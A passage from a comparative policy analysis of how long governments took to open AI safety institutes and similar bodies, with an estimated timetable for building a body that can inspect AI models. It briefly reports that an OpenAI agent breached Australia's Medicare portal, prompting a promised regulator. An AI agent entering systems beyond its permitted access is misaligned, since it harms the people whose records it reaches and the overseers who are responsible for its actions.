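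Singapore mostly renamed work it was already doing. In 2024 the government made its Digital Trust Centre, which dated from 2022, the country's safety institute. France began with a testing programme run by Inria, a computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement laboratory. In January 2025 the government set up a national institute, under the prime minister's security secretariat, to coordinate Inria and LNE with its cyber agency and a digital regulation unit. The government had no majority in parliament, but it didn't need a vote to coordinate existing bodies.

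*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reports that India consulted the public in October 2024. Three months later, the IT minister announced an institute that would distribute work among universities and other partners. The mission that funds it has a budget of about 104 billion rupees over five years, mostly for computing power and start-ups. It is hard to say when such a network opened, so this comparison does not include an opening time for it.

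### Comparing countries within each type

Bodies in the same system of government take different lengths of time to open, so the system does not determine the speed. In Westminster systems, the British taskforce took 2 months, the Australian AI institute was due to take 5 and the Canadian one took 7. The National Cyber Security Centre took 11, and Australia's interim disease centre opened 20 months after Labor came to power promising it.

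The other two types vary just as much. Among presidential countries, the American AI institute took 3 months and the Korean one 6, while CISA took 37. Among consensus systems, the EU AI Office took 2 months, HERA 12 and Switzerland's cyber office 20. Japan, which had a coalition government and a second chamber that can block most bills, took 2 months.

The fastest body in each type of system opened in 2 or 3 months. Within Britain, opening times differed by up to 9 months under the same constitution. How a body is legally set up is a better guide to its speed than the type of system, since the slowest body, CISA, was the only one of these that needed legislation before it could take its new form.

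For compulsory power, where the constitution should matter more, the evidence is mixed as well.

The British institute still had no powers 44 months after the first announcement, despite the government's large majority. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, when the opposition controlled the legislature and had just impeached the president. Both sides wanted the law, so divided government did not stop it.

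In Canada, by contrast, Justin Trudeau's minority government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, but it died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. While the bill was pending, the same government opened its institute in seven months.

The system of government still affects which steps can stall. In the United States, Congress can hold up both the statute and the budget, while a British prime minister can postpone new powers without losing a vote.

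### Rival explanations of speed

A leader's attention may help explain why some institutes opened quickly. CFG credits Rishi Sunak's support for the British institute's pace, and Kishida announced Japan's institute personally. Attention may matter even more before a government commits to an institute, but opening times don't include that period. They leave out Australia's 18 months without a commitment and the years in which other governments did nothing. However, the American institute had a director within three months, even though Joe Biden's executive order had not mentioned the institute.

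Summits and international meetings help to explain when governments announced their institutes, but not how quickly those institutes hired staff. Britain and the United States both used the November 2023 summit to present theirs. Canada launched its institute shortly before the international network first met, and France announced its own less than two weeks before hosting the Paris summit.

A crisis can change what a government is willing to do. Australia had dropped an advisory body that was expected to develop mandatory rules for AI, and its institute had no powers. OpenAI disclosed its agent's breach of the Medicare portal in September 2026. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that by 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was promising a regulator with financial penalties. The promise is not yet law, and Labor needs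 other parties' votes in the Senate. COVID-19 was a far bigger crisis, but HERA still took 12 months to set up and the UK Health Security Agency took 8.

Whether there was an obvious host for the new body is probably the best explanation for differences in opening time. Japan, the United States and the EU all had one and opened their bodies within three months. South Korea had to choose a host after making its promise, and the Swiss government spent seven months deciding which department would get its cyber office. This explanation is incomplete, since Britain's host department was itself only two months old.

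The choice of host can also cause difficulties later. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japanese institute contrasts Britain, where one ministry makes both policy and technical decisions, with Japan, where the Cabinet Office and several ministries send directives to a separate technical body.

**Closeness to AI companies.** London and San Francisco have many people who have worked on advanced models, which helps with recruitment. But the American institute took months longer than the British one to get access to American companies' models. Some developers told CFG that they worked with the British institute because of the quality of its work, not because it was the first.

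Existing expertise may explain some of the differences in speed. Singapore's existing centre was quick to test a frontier model, but Canada, which has three national AI institutes and many leading researchers, took longer to open its safety institute than Japan or the United States. Expertise seems to help most when the body that will do the testing already has it.

Copying earlier institutes probably spread the idea of having one without making it quicker to build. Korean officials visited Britain, the United States and Japan before designing their institute, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November*. Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, told senators that his country's institute was set up "much like" the British and Canadian ones. Yet the Korean, Canadian and Australian institutes took 5 to 7 months to open, compared with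 2 or 3 for the earlier British, American and Japanese ones.

Ten institutes are too few to measure how much each explanation matters. Even if each of the six explanations were either present or absent, there would be 64 possible combinations, and ten cases can cover at most ten of them. Britain had a committed leader, a summit deadline and nearby AI companies at the same time, so its speed cannot show which mattered most.

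Governments also copied one another's designs and worked towards the same summits, so the cases are not independent. A list of institutes leaves out countries where a leader was interested or a host was available but no institute was set up. Comparing several bodies in one country avoids some of these problems, since the constitution stays the same, but a cyber centre with hundreds of staff is a very different project from a small testing team.

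### A timetable for one body

Suppose a government publicly commits to creating a body with 100 technical staff, a budget for several years and the legal power to inspect AI models. The estimates below are in months from that commitment. They use the comparative table where it has a relevant figure and other cases where it does not.

| Step | Westminster, with a majority | Presidential, on the American model | Consensus, on the EU model |
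|---|---|---|---|
| Open a first unit | 2–11 | 3 | 2–12 |
| Secure a multi-year budget | 0–26 | 9–37 | 2–12 |
| Hire 100 technical staff | 28–42 | 27–69 | 28–60 |
| Gain power to inspect models | 12–34 | 9–37 | 32–64 |
| **Complete body (estimate)** | **28–42** | **27–69** | **32–64** |
| **Step that determines the finishing date** | **Hiring** | **Act of Congress and its funding** | **Passing and applying the law** |

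In the Westminster column, the hiring range comes from the British institute, which had about 90 technical staff after 28 months and over 100 after 42. The budget range runs from the taskforce's initial funding to the 2025 spending review. The range for inspection powers is an estimate because Britain has no AI law. Its lower end is the year Peter Kyle expected a bill to take, and its upper end is roughly how long Canada's public health agency waited for its act. If ministers start the bill at once, it should be ready before the team is.

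The American column is based on a single act that provides both the power and the money. The upper estimate for passing it is CISA's 37 months. The lower estimate is nine months, the time between a Senate committee's approval of the White House pandemic office and the final law. This assumes that a bill is nearly ready and that leaders attach it to a spending package. Most hiring has to wait for the act, because 100 specialists would cost about $47 million a year, several times the American centre's budget. The British institute took 18 to 32 months to grow from about two dozen technical staff to 90 or 100. Adding that to the time for passing the act gives 27 to 69 months.

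In the EU, passing the law takes 32 months if the institutions have already agreed on the main points and 64 if they start from a proposal, as they did with the AI Act. Hiring 100 people could take 28 months at the British pace, or 60 at the pace of the AI Office's safety unit, which reached about 40 people in roughly two years. The Commission can hire while the law is going through, so the body would be ready when the slower of the two is finished. A national government in a consensus system might be faster, especially if its parliament has one chamber and the coalition parties agree.

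The best-case timelines differ by only five months, but the worst-case timelines differ by more than two years. Any of the upper figures could be exceeded. Britain's institute has already passed its 42-month estimate and still lacks the power to inspect a model.
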